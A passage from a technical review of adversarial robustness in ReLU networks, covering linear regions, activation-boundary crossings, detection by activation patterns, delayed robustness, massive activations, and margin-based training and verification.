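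Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the region search and PGD gave similar results. With normal training and a Euclidean budget of 0.1, robust accuracy was 44% under the region search and 43% under PGD. In networks like this, following the slope finds adversarial examples about as often as searching the regions directly. But that doesn't show how much crossing boundaries contributes to an attack's success, because PGD recomputes the slope at each step, including after it enters a new region.

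The results were very different for an MNIST network that had been through adversarial training with a maximum-norm budget. Croce and colleagues attacked it with a Euclidean budget of 2.0:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91.8% |
| PGD, one start | 81.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 64.4% |
| PGD, 10,000 random starts | 53.6% |
| Region search | 3.2% |

DeepFool repeatedly moves to where the decision boundary would be if the network's current slope stayed the same. If the slope did stay the same all the way there, the first step would find the nearest adversarial example. The first step doesn't find it for most images, so the attack must have crossed activation boundaries that changed the slope.

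This result supports the crossing view more directly than the FGSM counts do, because here the starting slope clearly isn't enough. But it comes from one unusual network, tested in a different norm from the one used in training. It also doesn't show that the attack needed many crossings, since a few large slope changes could mislead a gradient-based attack just as well. In this network, the changes in slope made adversarial examples harder to find, which is a form of gradient masking.

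Neither paper reports how many boundaries separate an image from its nearest adversarial example. The 2019 search stores the activation pattern of every region it checks, so a lower bound would have been easy to get by comparing the pattern at the nearest adversarial example with the pattern at the original image. This comparison would also test the claim on the shortest attacks available instead of on FGSM steps of a fixed size.

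In networks that classify German traffic signs, Croce and colleagues found pairs of images that lay in the same linear region but looked quite different and were a significant distance apart. This is compatible with the tiny distances that Lee and colleagues measured, because a region can be very thin in one direction and long in others. The traffic sign images also lay on the decision boundary, where regions may have different shapes from those around ordinary test images.

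### Can the activation pattern give an attack away?

If attacks cross unusual boundaries, the activation patterns of the altered images might reveal the attacks. The defender normally doesn't have the original image, so a detector can't count the units that an attack has switched. It has to compare the image's pattern with what is typical of unaltered images.

Jamil and colleagues built such a detector for ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier whose activation pattern has about 6.3 million entries. They altered all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set using FGSM with ε = 0.01, then looked for units that were usually on for unaltered images and off for altered ones, or the reverse. For each new image, the detector checks these units and reports an attack if fewer than half are in the state typical of unaltered images.

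No single unit separated the two groups perfectly, and the best were on for about 80% of one group and 20% of the other. When Jamil and colleagues required a unit to be on for at least 77% of one group and off for at least 77% of the other, only five units qualified, but a vote among those five was right 83% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 54% brought in many more units and raised accuracy to 89.8% on test images. With newly chosen units, the same method reached 90.8% on DAmageNet, a public set of altered ImageNet images designed to fool many different networks.

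A detector with 90% accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms, because most images that a classifier sees are not attacks. The FGSM detector caught 96% of the altered validation images but also flagged 14% of the unaltered ones. At those rates, if one image in a hundred were an attack, only about 6% of the flagged images would be attacks.

The detector may also be responding to the noise that FGSM adds rather than to the network being fooled. FGSM changes every pixel by a fixed amount, which gives the image a fine-grained pattern that early layers can pick up, and the second of the 17 ReLU layers supplied the most units for the vote. FGSM rarely fools a network on every image, so the altered set probably included images that ResNet-50 still classified correctly. Jamil and colleagues ask whether their method detects attacks in particular or any unusual image. One could test it on images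 with random changes of ±0.01 in every pixel. If it flagged those too, its success would not help explain why attacks work.

The result gives little support to the crossing view because the detector uses which units are on, not how many boundaries the attack crossed. A unit can also be a good sign of FGSM noise without affecting the predicted class.

Jamil and colleagues tested no adaptive attack, but one would probably succeed. Whether a unit is on depends on the sign of its input, and the attacker can compute the gradient of that input. The attack could therefore try to change the label while keeping half of the chosen units in their usual states. With the five-unit detector, three would be enough. Croce and Hein note that most proposed defences were ineffective against attacks they were not designed for. Carlini and Wagner (2017), whom they cite, describe how to bypass ten detection methods.

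### The measurement still missing

None of these studies measured how much of the change in the score came from crossing boundaries, and more recent work hasn't either. In 2026, Fahradyan and colleagues counted boundaries in a small neighbourhood of an input, which doesn't show what happens along the path of an attack.

The calculation is simple. In the notation of the first section, with the class that wins after the attack as the rival class, the share of the change that comes from crossings is

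1 − g₀·d / (f(x + d) − f(x))

This needs only one gradient and the scores at the two ends of the line, so it would work on networks too large for ExactLine. It would also work on GELU networks, where it would measure the effect of the slope changing smoothly.

The calculation must use the slope at the original image, because the linear explanation is about that slope. Using the slope at the altered image can reverse the result. In the worked example, the change (0.1, 0.2) lowers f by 0.8, from 0.4 to −0.4. The slope at the original input predicts a drop of 0.2, so the share is 75%. The slope at the altered input, (0.6, 0.2), predicts a drop of 1.4, so the share would be −75%.

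A proper test would measure this share for successful FGSM and PGD attacks and for the nearest adversarial examples that a region search can find. On smaller networks, ExactLine could then divide the share among individual crossings to show whether it came from thousands of slight kinks or a few large ones.

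## Does a network become robust when boundaries move away from the data?

Some networks become harder to fool if training continues long after they have fitted the training data, even when that data contains no adversarial images. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) reported this in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They also reported that the networks' activation boundaries move away from the data at about the same time, and argued that this movement explains the added robustness. They call the effect delayed robustness, by analogy with grokking, in which test accuracy improves suddenly long after a network has fitted its training data. If their explanation is right, it supports the claim that a network with fewer boundaries near its data is harder to fool.

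### Counting the boundaries around an image

The frame-of-points count that Fahradyan and colleagues used comes from Humayun and colleagues, who draw P random directions at right angles to each other and place two points on each, at a distance r on either side of the image x. With their usual settings, P = 25 and r = 0.005, the frame has 50 points. They pass all 50 through the first layer and count the units whose input is positive at some points and negative at others, because the boundaries of those units cut through the frame. The layer's outputs then serve as the frame for the next layer. The total over all layers is the local complexity at x.

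The method is approximate because it assumes that the transformed points still outline the neighbourhood, which a ReLU layer can bend. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the distortion stayed low for r up to 0.014 but grew almost exponentially with depth at larger radii. Humayun and colleagues also compared their count with SplineCam, a program that computes the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice. The two measures followed a similar trend across 20 points in the training of an MNIST network.

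Low local complexity doesn't mean that an attack would cross few boundaries, because the frame is much smaller. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, more than 300 times the frame's radius. The frame also misses most boundaries within its radius, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions runs almost parallel to any given boundary. A flat boundary typically has to lie within about 0.0002 of the image for one of the 25 directions to reach it.

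A unit can leave the count because its input z(x) moves away from zero, or because its gradient ∇z shrinks so that the frame no longer changes z enough to switch the unit. Smaller unit gradients usually come with a gentler slope (see the fourth section).

### Descent, ascent and migration

Humayun and colleagues found that local complexity usually falls just after initialisation, rises until the network has fitted the training set, then falls again. They call this last phase "region migration". The first fall does not occur in some networks, including networks trained on MNIST that start with unusually large weights.

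The simplest example is a fully connected ReLU network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy under PGD attack began to rise and local complexity began its final fall. Local complexity also fell at random points in the input space, so the region boundaries had not just spread out into empty space. In SplineCam images of a slice of the input space through three training images, many of the region boundaries had gathered around the decision boundary.

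The same thing happened in a network that started with weights eight times the usual size. Humayun and colleagues compared slices of equal area late in training. Two slices near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 linear regions, while two farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018.

This arrangement suits a classifier because its scores can stay nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes, so the slope has to change mostly where the classes meet. Humayun and colleagues give roughly this explanation, but they don't know why the boundaries move so late.

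Delayed robustness also appeared in larger networks. A ResNet18 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10, began to resist PGD after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps, its accuracy under attack was almost equal to its ordinary test accuracy. The effect also appeared in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 on Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and in a small GPT language model trained on Shakespeare.

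The attacks used six maximum-norm budgets from 0.03 to 0.20. The smallest is close to 8/255, which *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) calls the typical budget.

Even if migration makes networks robust, it doesn't follow that attacks succeed by crossing many boundaries. After migration, a successful attack has to pass through the dense band around the decision boundary, so it could cross more boundaries than an attack on the same network earlier in training, when it was easier to fool.

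### Batch normalisation brings the boundaries back

Batch normalisation is a standard component of convolutional networks. For each unit, it subtracts the average input over the current batch of training examples and divides by the standard deviation σ. It then multiplies the result by a learned factor γ and adds a learned shift β.

Without the shift, this puts each unit's boundary as close as possible to the batch. Let u be the vector that enters the layer and w the unit's weights. The mean squared distance from the batch to the boundary w·u = μ is the average of (w·u − μ)² / ‖w‖². This is smallest when μ is the average of w·u, which is the value batch normalisation subtracts. With the shift, the mean squared distance becomes

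σ²(1 + β²/γ²) / ‖w‖²

so training can still move the boundary away by making β large compared with γ.

When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their CIFAR-10 convolutional network, local complexity was higher and delayed robustness disappeared. In the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, delayed robustness either disappeared or came much later. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising, with no sign of the boundaries migrating away from the data.

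These results fit the claim that nearby boundaries make networks vulnerable, because adding batch normalisation brought the boundaries closer and removed the robustness. But batch normalisation also changes the slopes and adds noise to training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries. The finding also has less practical importance because most convolutional classifiers use batch normalisation.

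Delayed robustness came earlier in deeper and wider networks, with larger batches and with more training data. It came later when the labels were random and when weight decay rose from 0 to 1. But results on weight decay conflict. In Patel and Montúfar's experiments on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, the late drop in local complexity seemed to come earlier with more weight decay. Humayun and colleagues themselves found that weight decay could either delay or hasten migration, depending on the amount.

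### A flat neighbourhood can mislead PGD

Moving activation boundaries away from an input doesn't necessarily move the decision boundary. Take a network with one input and a data point at x = 0. Early in training it computes

f(x) = 1 − (20/3)·[ReLU(x − 0.05) − ReLU(x − 0.35)]

and late in training

f(x) = 1 − 20·[ReLU(x − 0.15) − ReLU(x − 0.25)]

Both functions equal 1 around the data point, and both reach zero at x = 0.2. The nearest activation boundary has moved from 0.05 to 0.15, but the smallest successful attack is the same size.

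Robustness measured with PGD would nevertheless improve. Suppose the budget is 0.25 and PGD starts once, from a random point between −0.25 and 0.25. Wherever the function is flat, the gradient is zero and the attack can't move. Early in training, the attack succeeds if it starts above 0.05, a 40% chance. Late in training, it has to start above 0.15, a 20% chance. Measured robustness rises from 60% to 80%, although an adversarial example exists within the budget throughout training.

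This is gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) points out that a defender can cause it by accident. Real networks are rarely exactly flat, and a small gradient doesn't necessarily stop a maximum-norm PGD attack, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. Masking occurs only if the gradient vanishes or points the wrong way.

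Long training can make the loss gradient vanish. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the correct class's score pulls further ahead, so the network becomes increasingly confident. When the lead reaches about 17, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and part of the gradient becomes zero. The rest becomes zero at a lead of around 100. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients of this kind in ordinary convolutional networks that were trained on voting data and often gave one class a probability of exactly 1.

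If PGD used the training loss, some of the delayed robustness in the CIFAR-10 networks could come from this effect. It would also explain why weight decay can delay the gain, because smaller weights make the scores grow more slowly. It doesn't obviously explain why batch normalisation removes the gain. The MNIST networks are less susceptible to the effect because they were trained on squared error, which penalises scores that overshoot their targets.

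The attacks outside MNIST also took only ten steps of 0.0156, which can change a pixel by at most 0.156. Unless PGD started from a random point, it couldn't reach the limits of the two largest budgets, 0.16 and 0.20.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, gives another reason for caution. In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 networks ranked 33rd to 36th classified 88% to 90% of unaltered images correctly, but only about 60% under attack with a budget of about 8/255 (0.03), even though they had been trained for robustness. Humayun and colleagues' ResNet18 was narrow and had ordinary training, yet its accuracy under attack almost matched its test accuracy. If the attack's budget was 0.03 or more, the ResNet18 avoided most of the 28 to 30 percentage point drop seen in these much larger networks. A weak attack more likely explains at least part of the result.

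Humayun and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, and robustness to it rose during delayed generalisation too. They don't state the perturbation budget, so the result is evidence that robustness improved, but doesn't show by how much.

### Two groups repeat the experiment

Patel and Montúfar repeated the MNIST experiment with a four-layer network of 200 units per layer and 1,000 training images. They measured local complexity with their own formula instead of a frame of points. Local complexity again fell late in training as robustness rose, whether the initial weights were at the standard scale or at two or three times that scale. The pattern on MNIST therefore does not depend on the counting method or on one choice of starting weights.

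They saw some signs of the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, but fully connected networks classify those images poorly, so this evidence is weaker.

Their experiments leave several possible causes for the gain in robustness. When the initial weights were twice the standard scale, the mean slope fell along with local complexity, so either change could explain the gain. At the standard scale, robustness improved even when the mean slope rose (see the fourth section), though the slope may still have fallen relative to the scores. The network's internal representations also lost dimensions at about the time local complexity fell, and this loss is a third possible cause.

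Fahradyan and colleagues repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack rose as local complexity fell in a fully connected MNIST network with residual connections, a ResNet18, two image transformers and a small GPT. The transformers and the GPT kept their layer normalisation, which rescales each example's hidden vector separately. Unlike batch normalisation, it did not prevent the effect.

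AutoAttack is a better test than PGD alone. One of its losses is a ratio of differences between scores, so it doesn't shrink when all the scores grow by the same factor. If its gradient-free attack, Square, fools a network that gradient-based attacks can't, the gradients are probably masked. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2021) lists gradient-based attacks outperforming gradient-free ones as one sign that gradients aren't masked.

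However, Fahradyan and colleagues used a shortened AutoAttack. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), the standard version has fixed settings and includes targeted attacks, which push the input towards a chosen wrong class. Fahradyan and colleagues ran the gradient-based attacks with ten steps and five restarts, and ran Square, which doesn't use gradients, with 2,000 queries. They didn't run Square on the language models, so those results include no gradient-free check.

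The budgets were also small. For the ResNet18 and the image transformers, ε was 0.0025. With pixels between 0 and 1, that is less than one grey level out of 255 and less than a tenth of the typical budget of 8/255. For MNIST it was 0.03, compared with the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. So there is reasonable evidence that longer training protects some networks against very small changes, but much less that it protects them against attacks of the usual size.

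### How very large activations keep boundaries away

Fahradyan and colleagues attribute region migration to massive activations, the few very large hidden values described in the second section. These appeared late in training and reached about 15,000 in the ResNet18, 6,000 in the GPT and 2,000 in the larger image transformer.

Let x be the vector entering a layer, x_k its massive entry and x₋ₖ the other entries. For a unit with weights w and bias b, the proof makes two assumptions, for some η between 0 and 1:

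‖x₋ₖ‖ < η|x_k| and |w_k| > η‖w₋ₖ‖

So the massive entry must dominate the vector, and the unit must give that entry enough weight that the others can't cancel it. The distance from x to the unit's boundary is then at least

( |x_k|·(|w_k| − η‖w₋ₖ‖) − |b| ) / ‖w‖

which grows in proportion to x_k. For example, with x_k = 1,000, η = 0.1, w_k = 0.2, ‖w₋ₖ‖ = 1 and no bias, the boundary is at least 98 away.

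The theorem extends this to a fully connected network with residual connections. Each layer adds its ReLU outputs to its input, and because those outputs are never negative, a positive massive entry can't shrink on the way through. Meanwhile, by the bound from the second section, a ball of radius δ around the input can widen by at most a factor of 1 + α per layer, where α limits how far any weight matrix stretches a vector. The ball therefore meets no activation boundary if

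x_k > max [ (1 + α)^(ℓ−1) δ‖w‖ + |b| ] / ( |w_k| − η‖w₋ₖ‖ )

where the maximum is over every unit in every layer ℓ.

The second assumption is hard to satisfy because it must hold for every unit. In a layer of 200 units with random Gaussian weights, at least one unit's weight on the massive entry is usually less than a thousandth of its combined weight on the others. For the assumption to hold, the massive entry would then have to be more than a thousand times as large as the rest of the vector. Training may align the weights more favourably, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

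Even where the assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee robustness, because the network can still have a steep slope inside the ball.

Massive activations also can't be the only cause of region migration. Humayun and colleagues saw migration in fully connected networks without residual connections. When Fahradyan and colleagues trained such a network with eight layers, large values appeared in the first layer but faded in the later ones.

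### Language models during pretraining

Fahradyan and colleagues then looked at Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, massive activations grew as local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose. Models of other sizes showed the same trend.

The attacks changed the token embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text inside the model. Someone who can only type text can't make such small continuous changes, so the result provides little evidence about attacks through prompts. The gain also came relatively early in training, whereas in the image networks it came long after accuracy had levelled off. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that it came earlier in Pythia because the training set was much larger. But accuracy under attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so while a model is still learning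 to predict text, both may rise for the same reason.

### Removing the large activations

The strongest evidence for a causal link is the experiment described in the second section, in which Fahradyan and colleagues set massive activations to zero. The full results include a third network, Pythia 160M, and random controls for all three networks. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they were correct.

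| Network | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
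| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

Pythia 160M shows the same pattern as the other two networks. The loss of accuracy, an objection raised in the second section, may not explain the whole effect, because in the GPT accuracy fell by 59% of its original value but consistency fell by 97%.

The random controls damage the network too little to be a good comparison. A randomly chosen activation is usually orders of magnitude smaller than a massive one, so zeroing four random activations removes almost nothing. These controls show that zeroing a few values is harmless in itself, but they don't show what happens when a network is equally damaged and its boundaries don't move closer to the data. A better control would reduce accuracy by the same amount in some other way.

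In transformers, layer normalisation provides a rival explanation based on slope. It divides a hidden vector by the standard deviation of its entries. If a vector has 200 entries, one equal to 2,000 and the rest of size about 1, the standard deviation is about 141. Normalisation then makes the ordinary entries, and any small change the attacker has made to them, about 141 times smaller. If we zero the massive entry, the standard deviation falls to about 1 and the attacker's change enters the next block at nearly full size. The network becomes steeper and its units switch more easily. Consistency would therefore fall and local complexity would rise, even if the nearby boundaries did no harm.

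The theorem leaves out normalisation and attention, so it can't rule this out. In the residual MNIST network, which is a simpler case, zeroing the dominant activation raised the number of regions in a slice of the last layer's input space from 3,083 to 4,558. But the positions of that network's large activations depend on the class of the image, so removing them may remove much of the evidence for the correct class as well as the distance from the boundaries.

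### Separating distance from slope

If every activation boundary lies beyond the attack budget, the starting slope determines robustness completely. Let f be the correct class's lead over a rival and ‖g₀‖₁ the sum of the absolute entries of the slope at the input. The smallest maximum-norm attack that makes the rival win is then

f / ‖g₀‖₁

and moving the boundaries still further away changes nothing. Boundary distance matters only when crossings make the real distance differ from this prediction.

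The worked example from the first section shows the difference. At the input (0.5, 0), f is 0.4 and the slope is (−2, 0), so the predicted distance is 0.2. The real distance is 0.125, because the second unit switches on at x₂ = 0.1 and makes the score fall faster. If we move that boundary to x₂ = 0.2, the real distance rises to 0.2, while the score and slope at the input stay the same. Moving the boundary further doesn't change the real distance.

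Researchers could make this comparison using checkpoints from existing training runs. At each checkpoint, they would record local complexity, the predicted distance and the real distance, measured as the smallest budget at which a strong attack succeeds. If the predicted and real distances rose together, the change in slope relative to score would explain the gain. If the predicted distance stayed level while the real distance rose towards it, the receding boundaries would explain the gain. Patel and Montúfar's MNIST networks with standard initial weights would be a good first test, because their mean slope and local complexity sometimes moved in opposite directions.

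The comparison becomes less useful once a network is almost flat around its data, because the predicted distance is then very large and the real distance depends on where the score eventually starts to fall. An experiment could avoid this problem by extending the test proposed in the second section to two copies of the same network. In one copy, the boundaries would move away from the data while accuracy, scores and slopes stayed fixed. In the other, the slopes would shrink relative to the scores while local complexity stayed fixed. If only the second copy became more robust to the full AutoAttack and to adaptive attacks at 8/255, boundary distance would not be what protects the network.

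## Training that pushes boundaries away from the data

A training penalty can push activation boundaries away from the data directly, rather than relying on region migration. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, designed such a penalty to make networks harder to fool and easier to certify. Certifying an image means proving that no change within a given distance alters the label the network gives it. The penalty made certification much easier but improved resistance to attack less reliably.

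### Two distances

The penalty depends on two distances from an input x. One, d_B, is the distance to the nearest face of the linear region that contains x:

d_B = min over units z of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖*

This formula extends the one from the first section to other norms. ‖·‖* gives the Euclidean length of the gradient when the budget is Euclidean, and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries when the budget is in the maximum norm.

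The other, d_D, is the predicted distance from the previous section, extended to any norm:

d_D = min over rival classes of f(x) / ‖g₀‖*

Here f is the correct class's lead over a rival and g₀ is the slope of that lead at x.

No successful attack can be smaller than both distances, as explained in the first section. If d_D is no larger than d_B, the smallest successful attack has size exactly d_D, because the slope stays the same all the way to the decision boundary. If d_B is smaller, it is only a lower bound on the size of that attack.

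The worked example from the first section shows both cases:

f(x) = 1 − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.2) − 6·ReLU(x₂ − 0.1)

At (0.5, 0), d_B is 0.1 and d_D is 0.2, so the certificate is 0.1, while the nearest adversarial example is about 0.16 away. Raising the second unit's threshold from 0.1 to 0.25 increases d_B to 0.25 and leaves d_D at 0.2, so the nearest adversarial example is now exactly 0.2 away. The certificate has doubled, but the distance to the nearest adversarial example has grown by only about a quarter.

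The real distance to the nearest adversarial example might not grow. If the second unit's output weight were −0.01 instead of −6, that distance would be 0.2 even with the threshold at 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.25 would still double the certificate, but it would not make the network harder to fool at this input.

### The maximum-margin regulariser

Croce and colleagues call their penalty the maximum-margin regulariser, or MMR:

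MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

The constants γ_B and γ_D are target distances. Each term falls as its distance grows and reaches zero at the target. During training, d_D uses the true label and is negative for a misclassified image, so the penalty also pushes the network toward classifying that image correctly.

The original worked example has a penalty of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 when both targets are 0.25. Raising the second threshold to 0.25 removes the 0.6. To remove the remaining 0.2, training has to raise the score or flatten the slope until d_D reaches 0.25.

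Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the usual classification loss. Moving only the nearest face at each step would be slow, so Croce and colleagues average the first term over many faces. They start with the closest 10% of the hidden units' boundaries and reduce that share to 2% by the end of training. The best targets were usually 1.5 to 2 times the attack budget.

### Robust errors

Croce and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on four image datasets, including Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They compared MMR with ordinary training, adversarial training, and bound-based training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss within the budget.

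The first number in each cell below is the percentage of test images the network is known to get wrong within the budget, mostly because an attack succeeded. The second is the percentage without a proof of robustness. The true error lies between them, and a cell has a single number when the two are equal.

| Dataset and budget | Ordinary | Adversarial | Bound-based | MMR | MMR + adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
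| MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 74.0–100 | 3.0–100 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, L∞ 0.1 | 96.0–100 | 21.5–73.0 | 32.4 | 33.2–33.6 | 26.6–30.7 |
| Traffic signs, L∞ 4/255 | 63.0–99.5 | 29.5–81.0 | 36.1–36.6 | 49.5–49.6 | 38.3–38.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 2/255 | 91.0–100 | 52.5–88.5 | 46.6–48.0 | 57.5–61.0 | 47.9–54.2 |
| MNIST, L2 0.3 | 3.1–100 | 1.8–100 | 2.2–6.0 | 5.8–11.6 | 4.6–9.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, L2 0.3 | 57.1–100 | 20.4–100 | 18.5–21.7 | 25.4–35.3 | 26.2–39.1 |
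| Traffic signs, L2 0.2 | 33.3–99.2 | 23.8–98.6 | 28.7–34.7 | 36.2–36.9 | 32.1–33.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.1 | 47.2–100 | 35.8–100 | 43.9–49.0 | 50.6–57.1 | 43.9–53.3 |

MMR greatly reduced the provable error. On MNIST with the maximum norm, the solvers couldn't certify any image for the ordinary network but settled every image for the MMR network.

However, the error found by attacks was lower for adversarial training than for MMR in all eight rows. Adding MMR to adversarial training lowered this error only on CIFAR-10 with the maximum norm. This comparison makes adversarial training look somewhat better than it is, because attacks can miss adversarial examples and the solvers left many images undecided for the adversarially trained networks.

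With Euclidean budgets, MMR had a higher attack error than ordinary training on three of the four datasets, partly because it lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error on unaltered images rose from 23.3% to 40.9%.

### Which distance makes a network harder to fool?

MMR pushes both activation boundaries and decision boundaries away from the data, so its results don't show which one matters. Croce and colleagues therefore trained fully connected networks with the d_D term alone and compared them with networks trained with the full penalty.

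The table shows average Euclidean distances to an adversarial example, so larger numbers are better. The first number is a certified lower bound, and the second is the distance the Carlini and Wagner attack needed. The figures for ordinary training come from a separate comparison in the same paper. Test errors within each row differ by at most two percentage points.

| Network | Ordinary | d_D term only | Both terms |
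|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.34–0.98 | 0.35–1.69 | 0.69–1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.13–0.70 | 0.20–1.62 | 0.48–1.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 hidden layer | 0.18–0.53 | 0.31–1.30 | 0.50–0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 hidden layers | 0.05–0.44 | 0.13–1.15 | 0.68–1.18 |
| Traffic signs, 1 hidden layer | 0.33–0.57 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, 10 hidden layers | 0.08–0.48 | 0.12–0.48 | 0.64–0.67 |

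Adding the activation-boundary term raised the certified distance in every network, by a factor of 1.4 to 5.3. But on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the d_D term alone produced almost all the gain against the attack. In the Fashion-MNIST network with one hidden layer, adding the activation-boundary term cut the attack distance from 1.30 to 0.85.

For the traffic-sign networks, however, the certified distances with both terms (0.69 and 0.64) exceed the distances at which the attack succeeded without the activation-boundary term (0.63 and 0.48). The activation-boundary term therefore increased the distance to these networks' nearest adversarial examples, rather than just making them harder to find.

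That doesn't prove that fewer crossings caused the gain. The term favors a large |z|/‖∇z‖, which training can achieve by shrinking the units' gradients, and this tends to reduce the slope of the output too. Comparing d_D with the attack distance in the networks trained on the d_D term alone, as the previous section proposed, could separate the effect of fewer crossings from that of a smaller slope. Croce and colleagues didn't train any networks with the activation-boundary term alone, which would have tested more directly whether moving those boundaries helps.

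The traffic-sign network with one hidden layer also shows that attacks may have little need to cross activation boundaries. After MMR training, d_D was no larger than d_B for 99.97% of test images, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training, so the shortest attack on almost every image crossed no activation boundary. The average distance was only 0.69, while the ordinary network's was between 0.33 and 0.57. The distance therefore at most about doubled when nearly all the crossings were removed from the shortest attacks, and part of that gain came from the d_D term.

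Because they had exact distances for so many images, Croce and colleagues could also check the Carlini and Wagner attack. On 18.5% of the traffic-sign test images, the attack's change was at least 10% longer than the minimum, even though the scores are linear all the way to the nearest adversarial example. The attack distances in the table may therefore be too high. This check works only for some networks, since in the convolutional networks the exact distance could be computed for at most 0.09% of test images.

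### Enlarging regions to stabilise the gradient

Lee and colleagues also pushed activation boundaries away from the data, but they wanted gradients that stay the same under small changes, because people use gradients to explain a network's predictions. Their penalty averages

‖∇z(x)‖² + C · max(0, 1 − |z(x)|)

over the hidden units. In the distance |z|/‖∇z‖, the first term shrinks the denominator and the second keeps the numerator from falling much below 1. Nothing in the penalty depends on the label.

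In the MNIST network from the second section, the penalty raised the median distance to the nearest activation boundary from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98%. The network that lost one percentage point of accuracy reached a median of 0.0297. That distance is still only about a tenth of the Euclidean budget of 0.3 in the MMR experiments, so an attacker with that budget could cross boundaries around most images.

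The effect was smaller in an 18-layer residual network trained on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. Calculating exact distances took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured the largest change in the gradient within a small maximum-norm distance of each image. The median fell by about 6%, with no loss of accuracy.

Attacking these networks would not isolate the effect of region size. The penalty directly reduces the units' gradients, so any gain in robustness could come from smaller gradients rather than larger regions.

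### Pulling boundaries towards the data

Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, instead wanted more linear regions near the data early in training, so that a network could fit finer detail. For each ReLU layer, they penalize the length of the vector of inputs, divided by the number of units. The penalty is strongest at the start of training and then fades.

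Making |z| smaller brings a unit's boundary closer only if ‖∇z‖ doesn't shrink as well. Training could lower the penalty without moving any boundary, by dividing one layer's weights and biases by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten. In their experiments with two-dimensional data, though, the boundaries did move closer, and the number of regions, counted exactly, rose.

Wei and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and an image transformer on ImageNet. All four improved faster early on than with ordinary training, and their final accuracy was similar or slightly higher. The experiments measured accuracy, loss and region counts but not adversarial robustness, so they don't show whether the extra regions made the networks easier to fool.

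These networks would still be useful for testing the claim that nearby boundaries make a network vulnerable. When Fahradyan and colleagues brought boundaries closer by zeroing massive activations, they also damaged the network. Region seeding seems to avoid that damage. For a fair test, researchers would first have to confirm that the boundaries were still closer at the end of training, after the penalty had faded, and that the ratio of score to slope had not changed.

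### Why distant boundaries make proofs cheaper

Distant activation boundaries have a clearer benefit for verification. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) turned the search for an adversarial example into linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. A solver then either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists.

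The method first bounds each unit's input z between a lowest value l and a highest value u over all permitted changes. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and its output is z. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off and its output is zero. Such a unit is stable, and the solver can treat it as linear. Otherwise the unit may switch, and its output y needs a variable a that is either 0 or 1:

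y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 makes y equal z, and setting a to 0 makes y zero. With k unstable units, the solver may have to check up to 2ᵏ combinations.

In the worked example with a maximum-norm budget of 0.15, the first unit's input stays between 0.15 and 0.45, so the unit is stable. The second unit's input ranges from −0.25 to 0.05, so the unit can be on or off and both cases need checking. Raising the second unit's threshold to 0.25 keeps its input between −0.4 and −0.1, so the unit is always off. The network is then linear for every perturbation within the budget, and a single calculation of its lowest score, 0.4 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.1, proves that no attack succeeds.

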